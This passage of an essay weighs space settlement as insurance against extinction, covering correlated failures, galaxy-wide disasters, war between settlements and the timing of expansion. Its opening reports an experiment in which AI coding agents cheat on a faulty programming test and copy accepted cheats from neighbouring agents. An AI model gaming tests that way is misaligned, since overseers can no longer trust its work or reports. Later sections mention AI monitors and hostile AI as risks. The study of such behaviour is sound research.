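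To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the code of six neighbours. Every network contained one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that never did. The share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

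Warnings and fresh starts slowed or stopped the spread. When the planted honest agents warned their neighbours about the faulty test, 12% cheated after three rounds instead of 30%. But once the record contained an accepted cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. Handing the work to a new agent was more effective. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%.

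The choice of model mattered most. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. A mixed group of models could therefore include some that resist a fault that spreads through the rest. Relying on any one model for this would be risky, because in another experiment that Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than one of OpenAI's models did.

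Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one bad test, so the percentages probably don't carry over to other kinds of misconduct. The experiments are still good evidence that c depends on how copies communicate as well as on how their makers trained them. AI systems that share a record lose some of the protection of being separate, as did the linked predators and prey that rose and fell together. In the networks, watching honest neighbours fail also weakened that protection. In a separate experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six teammates' correct code fail the test, compared with none of those that saw an empty record.

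### What makes backups independent, and what it costs

People who preserve digital records have decades of practical experience with the same problem. *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage* (Baker, Shah and colleagues, 2005) models data kept on two disks. The data is lost if the second disk fails before anyone repairs the first. If nobody checks for hidden damage, the chance of losing the data within 50 years is 79%. Checking three times a year cuts it to 0.8%. But even with these checks, the chance rises to 7.8% if one failure makes the next come ten times sooner, for instance because the disks share a power supply.

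In the same model, each further copy multiplies the expected life of the data by

α × (average time between failures) / (time needed for repair)

where α is 1 if failures are independent and smaller if one failure hastens the next. For the disks that Baker and colleagues used as an example, a third copy makes the data last about four million times longer if failures are independent. With the strongest dependence they considered realistic, it lasts only ten times longer.

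They list several kinds of independence, and most have a counterpart in settlements:

- *Equipment.* Disks from one production batch have the same hidden defects and wear out at the same age. Buying different makes sacrifices bulk discounts. Replacing equipment gradually brings in variety at less cost, because later purchases use newer technology. Settlements founded over several generations would gain variety in the same way.
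- *Software.* Different programs protect against a single bug or virus but add to the cost of training and administration.
- *Location.* On 11 September 2001, a New York data centre was destroyed and a backup across the river took over as planned. The chaos in the streets then kept staff from reaching the backup, and eventually it could not continue unattended.
- *Control.* The British Library ensured that no single administrator could affect more than one copy. Baker and colleagues thought this probably worked better than requiring two people to approve each dangerous action, since in a crisis both may share the same wrong idea.
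- *Suppliers.* Copies that rely on one outside service fail when it does. Engineers can find some of these hidden links by cutting a system off from the network and seeing what breaks.

The last test would suit a settlement well. A colony that had gone ten years without deliveries, software updates or advice from Earth would have better evidence that it was an independent site than any engineering study could provide. Regular checks matter too, because a shelter whose stored seeds have died provides no protection, and its owners may not discover this until they need the seeds.

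Making copies more independent costs money, and the extra spending adds a risk of its own. Rosenthal's *Keeping Bits Safe* (2010) reports that keeping one copy of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) on disk for a year cost about $1.05 million in 2008. If costs fell by 30% a year, keeping an extra copy indefinitely would cost about $3.5 million. Identical systems are considerably cheaper to buy and run than different ones, but a single software bug can damage the same data in all of them. Rosenthal adds that every extra expense makes it more likely that the whole effort will end for lack of money. A settlement programme that depended on decades of public funding would face the same danger.

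The shared-cause model gives a rough idea of how much extra to pay for different designs. Suppose similar sites have a 1% chance per century of being lost together, different designs cut that to 0.1%, and each site also has a 10% risk of its own. Two different sites then have the same chance of total loss per century as three similar ones, 1.1%. A civilization that can afford only three similar sites would break even if each different site cost 50% more. At that price, twice the budget would buy either six similar sites, with a 1.0% risk, or four different ones, with a 0.11% risk. Variety is worth more to a civilization that already has several sites than to one building its second.

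It is hard to know c. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments cannot show that separately written programs fail independently at the very high reliability that life-critical systems need. The problem is worse for a civilization, which would have to go about 300 centuries without a shared failure before it could be 95% confident that c was below 1% per century. Knight and Leveson advised software engineers to copy hardware designers, who look for ways that several parts could fail together and change the design to remove them, rather than relying on chance to make their backups different.

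## When every new site can cause the disaster

A shared cause keeps the risk of total loss above some minimum, but that minimum is the same for three sites as for three thousand. A system-wide catastrophe, by contrast, starts at one site and destroys all of them. Expansion works as insurance if even one site survives, but each new site is another place where the catastrophe could start. Premise 3, that a new site adds little risk to the others, therefore depends on how likely each site is to start such a catastrophe.

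### The safest number of sites

Let m again be the chance per century that a site fails on its own, and let e be the chance per century that it starts a system-wide catastrophe. When both terms below are small, the chance of losing everything in a century is about

m^N + eN

The first term shrinks with every new site and the second grows by e. Another site is worth adding as long as m^N(1 − m), the amount it takes off the first term, is greater than e. If m is 10% and e is one in a million, the safest number of sites is six, with a total risk of about seven in a million per century. If e is one in a thousand, the safest number is three.

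The table shows the chance of total loss per century for m = 10%. For large numbers of sites, it uses the exact chance that at least one site starts a catastrophe, 1 − (1 − e)^N.

| Sites | e = one in a million | e = one in a thousand |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 6 | 0.0007% | 0.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | Almost certain |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | Almost certain |

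In the middle column, a civilization with a thousand sites is no safer than one with three, and one with about 105,000 sites faces the same risk as one that never left home.

The safest number of sites changes slowly with e. When m is 10%, making e ten times smaller raises the safest number by one. The number is higher when sites are less reliable. If m is 50%, it is 19 when e is one in a million and 9 when e is one in a thousand.

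Having too few sites is much worse than having slightly too many. In both columns of the table, having one site fewer than the safest number is as dangerous as having nine more. Someone who worries about system-wide catastrophes but can't estimate e therefore still has good reason to want the first few sites, and perhaps one or two extra.

A shared cause that destroys everything with probability c raises the total risk without changing the safest number of sites. If c is 1% per century and e is one in a million, going from six sites to a thousand raises the risk only from 1.0% to 1.1%. If shared flaws are that serious, e hardly matters until there are thousands of sites.

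If e is constant, adding sites brings the end closer, whereas in the backup-copy models a civilization whose sites never became safer had to keep adding more to have any chance of lasting forever. To have a chance of lasting forever here, the civilization must reduce e quickly enough that the sum of eN over all future centuries is finite. If it spreads in all directions at a steady speed, its number of sites grows with the cube of time, so e has to fall by a factor of more than sixteen each time the civilization's age doubles. If the number of sites grows logarithmically, e has to fall only slightly faster than 1/t.

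People may also have reasons to settle far more sites than is safest. *Strategy for the Search for Communicative Benevolent Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2026) supposes that a few settlements, one every 100,000 years, would solve extinction risk. In its model, people keep settling anyway because communication between stars takes fewer resources over short distances, and they fill most of the galaxy within a billion years. Under those assumptions, almost every settlement adds e but no useful insurance.

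### Danger per site and danger in total

The term eN grows with the number of sites if every new site brings its own danger, but splitting a fixed population into more sites need not add any. Suppose a civilization runs 10,000 laboratories, each with a one in 10 billion chance per century of starting a system-wide catastrophe. The total chance is one in a million whether the laboratories are all on one planet or spread over ten. Each site's e falls as the number of sites rises, so eN stays the same and more sites only make the civilization safer.

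The danger grows if settlement leads to more people and more laboratories, or if each site repeats risky work that one site could have done for everybody. It also grows if each site decides for itself what to allow. If a single authority has a 10% chance of wrongly approving an experiment that would destroy everything, the chance that at least one of ten independent authorities approves it is 65%.

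A related model counts people instead of places. Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, was concerned that biotechnology might give thousands or millions of individuals the power to end civilization. A later paper, *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021), gives the formula for N independent actors who each have a probability P of doing so in any year:

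median lifetime in years = ln(0.5) / (N ln(1 − P))

When P is small, the median lifetime is about 0.69/(NP) years. With 3,000 actors who each have a one in a million chance per year of causing the disaster, it is 231 years. With 30,000 actors, it is 23 years. An actor who is three times as dangerous counts as three actors. Half of the remaining civilizations end in each median lifetime, so only about one in 10^24 is left after 80 median lifetimes. Sotos offered this as a possible explanation for why we haven't detected other civilizations in the galaxy.

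The lifetimes in these examples are illustrations, because the value of P is assumed. Whether dispersal helps in the model depends on how far one actor's weapon reaches. Three thousand actors on a single planet have a 26% chance per century of ending civilization. If they move to three planets, a thousand on each, and can destroy only the planet they live on, the chance of losing all three in the same century is 0.09%. If one attack can reach all three, the chance is still 26%. Distance protects fairly well against the accidental spread of disease, so Sotos's main example probably supports dispersal for a fixed population.

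### Disasters that could cross the galaxy

A disaster counts towards e in a civilization spread over many stars only if it can cross the space between those stars. Stone (2025) argues in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* that some could. The essay builds on a remark by the novelist Charlie Stross that a single civilization releasing hostile self-replicating probes would ruin the galaxy for everyone. Stone sets aside disasters that settlement would protect against, such as nuclear war and supernovae, and gives personal estimates for ten that might destroy a civilization of any size.

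| Disaster | Chance that it is possible | Chance that it would end a galactic civilization if it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating machines | 100% | 75% |
| Artificial superintelligence | 100% | 80% |
| Conflict with aliens | 75% | 90% |
| Vacuum decay | 50% | 100% |
| Strange matter, which might convert ordinary matter on contact | 20% | 80% |
| Decay of subatomic particles | 10% | 100% |
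| Changes to the constants of physics | 10% | 100% |
| Interactions with other universes | 10% | 100% |
| Collapse of society or loss of its values | 10% | 100% |
| Time travel | 10% | 50% |

Stone thinks this list probably covers less than half of the real dangers. Even if each star system is very unlikely to start such a disaster, hundreds of millions of independent systems over billions of years would make one almost certain. Stone thinks the most likely motive is a wish to end suffering on a vast scale, though a system could also start a disaster by accident.

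If the estimates are independent, they imply a 99.6% chance that at least one of the ten is both possible and deadly enough. Most of that confidence comes from machines, superintelligence and aliens, for which Stone assumes that attackers eventually beat defenders. Excluding those three lowers the chance to 74%, and also excluding vacuum decay lowers it to 48%.

The step to near-certainty is also weaker than it looks. Any constant risk becomes a near-certainty given enough time, so the length of time matters. With 100 million systems and e at one in a trillion per century, a galactic civilization would last a million years on average. If e were a million times smaller, the average would be a trillion years, about 70 times the present age of the universe. Nobody can reliably tell which of these figures is closer to the truth.

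Toby Ord makes a similar point in a passage quoted in Stone's follow-up essay, *Introduction to the Vulnerable Universe Hypothesis* (2026). If people settled 100 billion star systems, every century would expose them to 100 billion centuries' worth of any risk that nobody can defend against. Ord concludes that settlement reduces some risks but also has "a systematic risk-increasing effect". Security therefore rises at first as a civilization spreads and then falls. Keeping the risk from 100 billion systems below 1% per century would require e to be below one in ten trillion.

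This contradicts the claim by Wright and colleagues that threats to a species decrease with its size. They granted that a civilization might destroy itself along with all its colonies, but only during the short period when it was both able and inclined to. That is reasonable if weapons have a limited range, but the period may never end if some disasters spread without limit.

Stone's follow-up essay is less confident than the first. Stone puts the chance that galaxy-ending disasters are possible at between 20% and 70%, "depending on the day", and argues that such a disaster becomes inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, numerous and different enough to act independently. Removing any of these conditions would reduce the danger. Stone expects there is a best number of independent colonies, high enough to survive local disasters but low enough to coordinate or monitor. That number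 also depends on physics. If triggering vacuum decay took the energy of a hundred stars, a settlement with one star could not do it alone.

Stone suggests that caution becomes less attractive if other civilizations exist, because staying small would leave them in control of the dangers. Those civilizations would add to the total risk, but by the same amount however many sites humans founded. The safest number of human sites would therefore be unchanged unless expansion let people influence what the others did.

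### Whether anyone could cause them

A reader in the discussion of Stone's first essay objected that most of these disasters can be defended against or depend on doubtful physics. The reader argued that a civilization able to surround a star with solar collectors would be almost impossible to wipe out unless physicists are badly wrong, and thought Stone had identified "unacknowledged tail risks" of interstellar travel but had not shown that it would probably end in disaster. Stone replied that any single disaster could probably be disregarded, but that at least one or two were likely to be possible.

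Another reader, Lukas, pointed out that the 50% figure for vacuum decay came from a survey about whether it could happen in principle. The people surveyed thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger it. Stone replied that sufficiently advanced technology can bring about anything the laws of physics allow. Lukas gave the counterexample of a black hole with a mass of 10^100 kg. Physicists can describe how it would behave, but nobody could build it, because the observable universe contains only about 10^53 kg. This seems a good answer to Stone's general principle, though it leaves open whether vacuum decay would take an impossible amount of energy.

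Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, calculates that pulling the stars of the Milky Way apart would require about as much energy as converting 3,000 suns entirely into energy, and would take at least tens of millions of years. This is a convincing reason to doubt that a weapon could destroy a galaxy by brute force, but it doesn't apply to a disaster that spreads by itself, which would need only a trigger.

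Ćirković dismisses vacuum decay as speculation and recommends the "asteroid test" for such small probabilities. Under this test, a human-made risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the largest unavoidable natural one. The traditional benchmark is an asteroid that causes human extinction, at about one chance in 100 million per year. That is one in a million per century, the same as e in the middle column of the table of sites. Accepting such a risk once is reasonable, but if a million sites each accept it, the chance that at least one destroys everything within a century is 63%. The test needs to apply to the total risk from all sites, so each site's allowance has to shrink as the number of sites grows.

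### Whether defence or distance would help

Self-replicating machines and hostile AI systems are easier to imagine than vacuum decay, but people might be able to fight them. Lukas thinks a technologically advanced civilization could detect and destroy such machines before they became powerful enough to threaten it. An attack from far away also has to concentrate a lot of energy on a small target, and a target that moves unpredictably is hard to hit. Stone argued in the first essay that there is always a stronger weapon, but leans towards defence in the follow-up. Stone suggests, for example, surrounding star systems with debris that would destroy anything arriving at close to the speed of light.

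Even weak defences could make a large civilization safer than a small one. Suppose each site has a 10% chance of fighting off an attack, independently of the rest. An attacker in a civilization of six sites has five targets and destroys them all 59% of the time. In a civilization of 100 sites, an attacker destroys all 99 targets about 0.003% of the time. The larger civilization has more possible attackers, but the overall danger, N × e × 0.9^(N − 1), peaks at nine or ten sites and then falls rapidly. This protection requires the sites' defences to fail independently, so they can't all be the same. The case against having many sites is therefore strongest for disasters that no site can resist.

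In the discussion of Stone's first essay, one reader suggested that probes leaving in opposite directions at close to the speed of light would separate at nearly twice that speed, so no disaster could reach them all. Another reader corrected the physics. Two probes each travelling at 70% of the speed of light move apart at about 94% of it, as measured from either probe, so a signal from one can still reach the other. The expansion of the universe would carry them out of each other's reach, but by one estimate in the discussion that would take about 20 billion years.

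A head start gives limited protection. If vacuum decay began at home a thousand years after a probe left at 70% of the speed of light, it would catch the probe about 2,300 years later. At 99%, the probe would have about 99,000 years. A probe that stopped to found a settlement would lose its lead, so the first reader accepted that civilization could survive only as a thin, constantly moving shell around a growing region of destruction. Distance is more useful against slower disasters. A settlement 50 light-years from an attacker whose machines travel at a tenth of the speed of light could have up to 450 years' warning.

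### Monitors and shared values

Settlers could also reduce e directly. Lukas suggests sending AI monitors with them to prevent dangerous projects, and expects very capable AI to arrive long before interstellar settlement, leaving plenty of time to find good solutions. In another discussion of Stone's essay, a reader argued that superintelligent AI would already control the physical world by the time an interstellar civilization existed. Stone replied that the first mission might leave earlier and start an ungoverned expansion. Later, faster ships could probably catch up, but the settlers might refuse to be governed by an AI.

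Identical monitors at every site would reduce e but add a new way for all the sites to fail together. Suppose monitors cut e from one in a thousand to one in a million, but have a 1% chance per century of failing everywhere in a way that destroys every site. For a civilization with a thousand sites, they reduce the total risk from 63% to 1.1%. For one with three sites, they raise it from 0.4% to 1.1%. Such monitors are therefore more attractive for a civilization with many sites than for one founding its first few colonies.

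Stone considers shared values one of the strongest reasons to be less alarmed. If advanced civilizations tend to reach the same moral conclusions, or use similar AI systems that do, few of them will risk destroying the universe. They only have to agree not to do anything that could cause such a disaster.

But similarity also carries a risk. If every site makes exactly the same choices, the chance of a system-wide catastrophe falls from about eN to e, but the chance of losing every site separately rises from m^N towards m. With six sites and the original numbers, the risk would rise from seven in a million to about 10%. It is better for settlements to agree on a short list of things never to do and differ in most other ways.

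### War and drift between settlements

War between settlements requires no new physics. Torres (2018) argues in *Nautilus* that it could make a civilization that spreads across space more likely to annihilate itself than one that stays at home. Settlers in different environments would evolve, modify their bodies and minds, and develop their own languages, religions and governments. They would struggle to understand or trust each other. Each settlement would then arm itself in case the others attacked, and the others would see this as a threat. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and it can lead to war even if everyone wants peace.

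On Earth, governments help keep the peace between people who don't trust each other. Torres thinks space is too big for a government to do the same there. A signal takes about 20 years to reach a planet 20 light-years away, and a ship travelling at a quarter of the speed of light takes about 80. Deterrence would also be unreliable, because with a huge number of civilizations, the victim of an attack might not know who to retaliate against. A civilization that feared a future attack could therefore strike first.

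Ćirković replies that distance makes interstellar war nearly pointless. The attackers would have to supply an expedition over many light-years, while the defenders, at home, could destroy whatever the attackers had come to take. Billions of undefended stars would offer the same resources. Beings that no longer evolve by natural selection might also lose much of the aggression it produced. And if diversity leads to war, it should be more dangerous on Earth, where enemies are within easy reach. Ćirković thinks Torres's argument would therefore also justify suppressing differences between people on Earth, a conclusion he finds repugnant.

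Ćirković is right that wars of plunder between stars make little sense, but Torres's security dilemma starts with fear, and a frightened civilization gains nothing by attacking an undefended star. Ćirković also expects harmful ideologies to spread through radio signals and self-reproducing software, which take fewer resources to send than fleets. This makes invasion less likely, but it is another reason to doubt that distant sites would fail independently.

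How much war weakens the insurance depends on how much it raises the chance that no one survives. Suppose a civilization has six sites, each with a 10% chance per century of failing on its own, and every pair has a 1% chance per century of a war that destroys both. The chance of losing all six in a century rises from one in a million to about 94 in a million, roughly the same as for four sites that never fight. War would remove much of the benefit of dispersal, but six sites would still be about a thousand times safer than one. Conflict has to spread to every site before it makes expansion worse than staying at home. Torres's worry about constant fear and suffering is a separate objection, which would apply even if some settlement always survived.

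### Deudney's six dangers and Gottlieb's assessment

The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose forthcoming book partly inspired Torres, made a broader case against space expansion in *Dark Skies* (2020). In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) summarizes that case as six dangers and examines them.

| Danger described by Deudney | Gottlieb's response |
|---|---|
| Settlement creates new opportunities for violent war | This may be a real problem, especially between distant societies |
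| People use asteroid-deflection technology to aim asteroids at Earth | Launch sites across the solar system could also deflect more natural asteroids, and sooner |
| Settlers abandon limits on dangerous technology | Superintelligent AI will probably arrive before or alongside settlement anyway |
| Settlement makes totalitarian rule more likely | Stricter limits on freedom in harsh places need not cause suffering on a vast scale |
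| Descendants become alien to one another | Technology may change people just as much on Earth, and distant laboratories could make some research safer |
| New technology brings unknown hazards | It probably will, but worse lives in some settlements could still be worth living |

The response on asteroids is weaker than it looks because, by the benchmark Ćirković uses, natural asteroids have only about a one in a million chance per century of causing human extinction. If settlement created even a slightly greater chance than that of someone steering an asteroid into Earth, it would do more harm than better deflection could prevent. Settlements that survived could still make up for this, but the deflection system itself would leave people on Earth worse off.

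Gottlieb cites an estimate by Kevin Kohler, based on the British, Mongol, Roman and Russian empires, that a government can function if messages take no more than about three months to arrive and an army no more than about six. Mars is within those limits at some launch opportunities, but even the nearest star is far outside them. Common government is therefore most feasible inside the solar system, where settlements could also most easily attack each other. Both government and conquest would be much harder around other stars. Torres's argument is most worrying if weapons eventually cross interstellar space more easily than police or armies can.

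Gottlieb tentatively concludes that people should settle space, though without much confidence in the moral and factual assumptions behind that conclusion. That seems fair given the evidence about conflict. *The nutshell kings* (2022), which also defends settlement, accuses critics of "false urgency". It mocks the ethicist Marko Kovic's warning that people may not establish rules for space "before it is too late", asking, "Too late for what exactly?" Plausibly, it could become too late to get everyone to agree, since a colony that can survive alone can also refuse to follow rules made elsewhere. For this reason, according to Stone's summary of Deudney, a self-sustaining colony on Mars would already be the point of no return.

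### The case for moving as one body

Harry (2026) argues in *Retaining Earth's Habitability Beyond the Life of the Sun* that a civilization migrating to another star should move all at once. Settlers who left in separate groups would lose close contact with home and develop their own ideologies and technology. After a few million years, a more powerful branch might return and wipe out the original civilization. Harry accepts that spreading over many stars protects against a single astronomical disaster. But Harry considers such disasters predictable and the development of civilizations unpredictable, and so sees fragmentation as the greater risk.

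This comparison leaves out the danger that the undivided civilization destroys itself. By the formula above, one site is safer than two only if e is greater than m(1 − m). If each site has a 10% chance per century of destroying itself, staying together is safer only if a second site has more than a 9% chance of starting a system-wide catastrophe. If m is only 0.1%, the threshold is about 0.1%.

Harry says that a civilization can last a very long time only if its chance of destroying itself each year is almost zero. A civilization that had achieved this might sensibly move together, but it would have little need for insurance against its own mistakes. Harry's preferred plan is to stay on Earth and protect it from the ageing Sun with a giant sunshade. If the shade failed, the biosphere could die within hours, so the plan includes a temporary shade and a full replacement, both stored on the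 Moon.

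## Expanding now or waiting to learn more

A civilization that knows how many sites it wants still has to decide when to build them. Whether it should start at once depends mostly on how dangerous waiting would be and how much people would learn in the meantime. People who accept premise 4, that AI will make expansion possible soon and at small cost, usually conclude that it should.

### Garrett's race between AI and settlement

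Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, argues for expanding into space quickly because AI and space technology develop at different speeds. AI is mostly a computing problem, while space travel has to deal with energy, materials and the limits of the human body. Garrett expects AI to surpass human intelligence perhaps within a few decades, and a self-sustaining settlement on another planet to take many decades or even centuries. A civilization can therefore build dangerous AI while all its people still live on one planet. The danger starts before AI becomes superintelligent, because rival states could give it control of weapons, and a conflict could then escalate into nuclear war.

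Settlements would let some people survive a disaster on one planet and learn from it. Garrett also suggests testing advanced AI at isolated outposts away from Earth, although dangerous software could still reach Earth by radio.

Garrett assumes that AI destroys technical civilizations before they settle other planets, estimates that they therefore last 100 to 200 years, and checks this against the lack of alien signals. With optimistic figures for the origin of life and intelligence, the number of civilizations in the galaxy at any time is about 0.01 times their average lifetime in years, so Garrett's estimate gives one or two. But a lifetime of 1,000 years would give ten, which astronomers could miss almost as easily. Less optimistic figures for the origin of life would explain the lack of signals without any disaster.

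Garrett notes that machines are well suited to space travel, so an AI system that destroyed its makers might spread further than they would have. The disaster therefore usually explains the silence only if it destroys the machines too. Ivliev accepts that the danger is real but finds it hard to explain why a civilization that survived it would not send out at least some quiet probes or archives.

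If the hazard is constant, an average lifetime of 100 to 200 years means a 39% to 63% chance of destruction per century, and a 14% to 26% chance during a thirty-year wait. Delay would then be very dangerous, but even leaving tomorrow wouldn't solve the problem if dangerous AI arrives in a few decades and a colony takes longer than that to become self-sufficient. Garrett also calls for strict international regulation of AI, though he doubts that states can make it work. Slowing dangerous AI would at least give people more time for settlement and safety research.

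### A refuge that comes too late

Turyshev (2026), in *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, gives a formula for the value of a settlement that takes time to build. Let f(t) be the chance per year of a disaster that kills everyone on Earth, and q(t) the chance that the settlement would survive if the disaster came in year t. Over T years, the settlement reduces the chance of losing everyone by

∫₀ᵀ f(t) q(t) dt

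Until the settlement can carry on without Earth, q is zero. A colony finished the year after the disaster protects nobody.

In Turyshev's example, the risk is 1% over a century, spread evenly, and the settlement has a 90% chance of surviving once it is ready. A settlement ready today would remove 0.90 percentage points of that risk, one ready in 30 years would remove 0.63, and one ready in 60 years would remove 0.36.

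Each year saved is worth about 0.009 percentage points, so a crash programme that finished ten years early would be worth about 0.09. If rushing added a one in a thousand chance (0.1 percentage points) of a disaster that destroyed everything, it would do more harm than good. If the risk were 20% per century instead of 1%, saving ten years would be worth roughly twenty times as much, which could justify a somewhat riskier programme.

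The example also assumes that danger is spread evenly over the century. If half of the 1% instead fell in the first 30 years, because people had powerful technology but hadn't yet learned to control it, the settlement would remove only 0.45 percentage points. People who think the next few decades are unusually dangerous often support settlement for that reason, but a slow settlement would come too late to protect against most of that danger.

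The type of disaster matters even more. If a settlement had only a 10% chance of surviving a hostile AI system, the 0.63 points would shrink to 0.07. Garrett's argument therefore depends on settlements being able to resist AI as well as being ready in time.

### What AI can speed up

The 30 years in the example are an assumption. Turyshev thinks recoverable habitats, pilot plants for local resources and experiments with artificial gravity are credible goals for the next 10 to 20 years, given steady funding. Broad local industry would take several more decades. Turyshev says nobody can yet say when a population could continue without Earth.

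Part of the difficulty is the amount of equipment a settlement needs. In Turyshev's model, a settlement of 1,000 people that grows by 1% a year needs about 1.8 tonnes of new and replacement equipment per resident each year. Making it locally would raise the settlement's average electricity demand from 11.8 to 19.5 megawatts. In one case, adding 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year completes the planned stock in about 13 years, but adding 1,000 tonnes a year never completes it because old equipment wears out too quickly.

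Capable AI and robots could help with much of this. If a settlement's capacity grows by 5% a year after replacements, it takes 46 years to grow tenfold, compared with 23 years at 10%. But AI saves time only on the steps it speeds up. Turyshev gives the example of a repair that takes 18 hours, eight of them spent finding the fault. An AI system that finds the fault in one hour cuts the repair to 11 hours. If the crew also has to wait 30 days for a part, the same improvement cuts the total from 738 hours to 731.

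Human biology may be the slowest step. Gravity on Mars is 38% of Earth's, and nobody knows whether people could have healthy pregnancies and raise healthy children there. In experiments with mice, the lowest gravity that preserved certain muscle functions was 67% of Earth's, though this doesn't establish a limit for humans. Finding out whether children born on Mars can have healthy children would take at least a generation, however many robots were available. Rotating habitats could supply more gravity, but engineers would have to build and test them first.

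Premise 4 is therefore much more plausible for machines than for people. AI might soon make it cheap to send equipment, archives or copies of itself elsewhere, but it is much less likely to produce a second self-sufficient human population within a few decades.

### Protecting people on Earth instead

Money spent on a settlement could also pay for protection on Earth, so Turyshev compares the two. Let p be the chance of the disaster, q the share of that risk that a settlement would remove, and e the share that prevention or shelters on Earth would remove. V is the value placed on avoiding the loss, B stands for other benefits and C for cost. The settlement is the better choice only if

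Vp(q − e) + (B_settlement − B_Earth) > C_settlement − C_Earth

Any new danger that the settlement creates has to come off its side of the comparison.

Suppose that the settlement's extra cost is a thousandth of V, that other benefits are equal, and that measures on Earth would remove half the risk. A settlement that removes 90% of the risk is worth the extra cost if the chance of the disaster is above 0.25%. If it removes only 60%, the chance has to be above 1%. If it removes no more than the measures on Earth do, it isn't worth any extra cost as insurance.

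These figures assume that the settlement is ready now. If it takes 30 years, it removes only 63% of the risk over the first century, and the threshold rises to about 0.77%. If it takes more than about 44 years, the settlement removes less of that century's risk than measures on Earth that take effect immediately. The settlement compares better over five centuries, when a 30-year wait makes little difference and it removes about 85% of the risk, provided that the danger lasts that long.

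Several researchers have studied refuges on Earth. Jebari (2015), in *Existential Risks: Exploring a Robust Risk Reduction Strategy*, proposed isolated, self-sufficient, continuously occupied underground refuges, which could work even if a disaster came without warning. Turchin and Green (2017), in *Aquatic Refuges for Surviving a Global Catastrophe*, suggested adapting nuclear submarines. Whole countries might serve as refuges from pandemics. Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *The Prioritization of Island Nations as Refuges from Extreme Pandemics*, compared 20 island nations and ranked Australia first, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. These countries already have farms, hospitals, industry and breathable air.

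Beckstead (2015) was more sceptical in *How Much Could Refuges Help Us Recover from a Global Catastrophe?* Bunkers, submarines and isolation already protect some people, and few disasters would kill all of them while sparing those in a purpose-built refuge. The same objection applies to a colony, which adds protection only against disasters that would kill everyone on Earth, including people in the best shelters, but spare the colony.

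Ezell, Lazarian and Loeb (2022), in *A Lunar Backup Record of Humanity*, argue that an archive on Earth may not be safe even in a remote place, and that survivors might not know it exists. They propose storing books, research, films, satellite images and genetic data on the Moon, about 10 petabytes in total, along with a record of the events leading up to any disaster. Work on the archive could begin long before a settlement was self-sufficient. But Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that whether it helped civilization recover would depend on the settlers' ability to survive without Earth; until they could, there might be no one to read it.

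Protection on Earth seems the better first step against most of the disasters that people know how to describe. Turyshev points out that a spacecraft has already changed an asteroid's orbit, and that protected food production could help after a volcanic eruption or nuclear war blocked sunlight. Neither protection on Earth nor space settlement offers much against a hostile AI system that can search the whole planet and send machines into space, so prevention matters most for that danger.

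### What delay costs on a cosmic scale

Some arguments for expanding quickly have nothing to do with insurance. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimates how many potential lives are lost by delaying expansion into space. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has about 10^13 stars. If computers around each star could perform 10^42 operations per second, and simulating a human mind takes 10^17 operations per second, the supercluster could support 10^38 human lives every century. Each second of delay would then lose about 10^29 potential lives. If each star instead supported ten billion biological people and no simulated minds, the loss would still be more than ten trillion potential lives per second.

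Bostrom nonetheless concludes that someone who wants as many good lives as possible should care far more about whether expansion eventually happens than about when. Galaxies last for billions of years, while anything people do now is likely to bring expansion forward by years or decades at most. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he estimates that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years. EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes that writers often use Bostrom's phrase for the loss from failed expansion, although it originally meant the loss from delay.

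Bostrom makes an exception for people who count only effects on those who are alive now or will exist anyway. They might want technology to develop quickly so that people living today could survive to enjoy it. They would have to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people die of old age before the technology arrives, so they would accept more danger for the sake of speed.

The expansion of the universe also puts galaxies out of reach. In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates that about 20 billion galaxies are close enough for a signal sent today to reach them eventually, and that about three slip out of reach every year. Ord concludes that this is not really a reason to rush.

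Waiting ten million years would put only about 0.2% of these galaxies out of reach, and waiting 100 million years about 2%. The loss would reach a fifth after a billion years and four fifths after ten billion.

Each year of delay shrinks the reachable universe by about one part in five billion. Ord points out that waiting a year would be worthwhile if it brought an equally tiny improvement in the speed of spacecraft, the chance of success or the quality of the civilization that arrives.

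Better spacecraft could make a much bigger difference than that. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) estimate how many galaxies probes could reach at different speeds, given the fuel they would need to slow down on arrival.

| Launch speed, as a share of the speed of light | Fuel for slowing down | Galaxies within reach |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 116 million |
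| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 762 million |
| 99% | Antimatter | 4.1 billion |

A civilization that waited ten million years would lose 0.2% of the galaxies within reach. If it used that time to improve its probes from 50% to 80% of the speed of light, it would still reach more than six times as many galaxies as it would have by launching the slower probes immediately.

The title refers to the six hours that collectors around the Sun would need to supply the energy for launching the fusion probes, two for each of the 762 million galaxies. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine machines building these collectors out of Mercury. The machines start with one square kilometre of solar panels and use the energy from each new batch of collectors to mine material for the next, taking the whole planet apart in 31 years. This requires full automation and machines that can copy themselves, which Armstrong and Sandberg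 expect some time in the next few millennia. They also assume that the part of each probe that copies itself weighs only 30 grams. If it weighed 500 tonnes, the fusion launches would take 11,400 years of the collectors' output instead of six hours.

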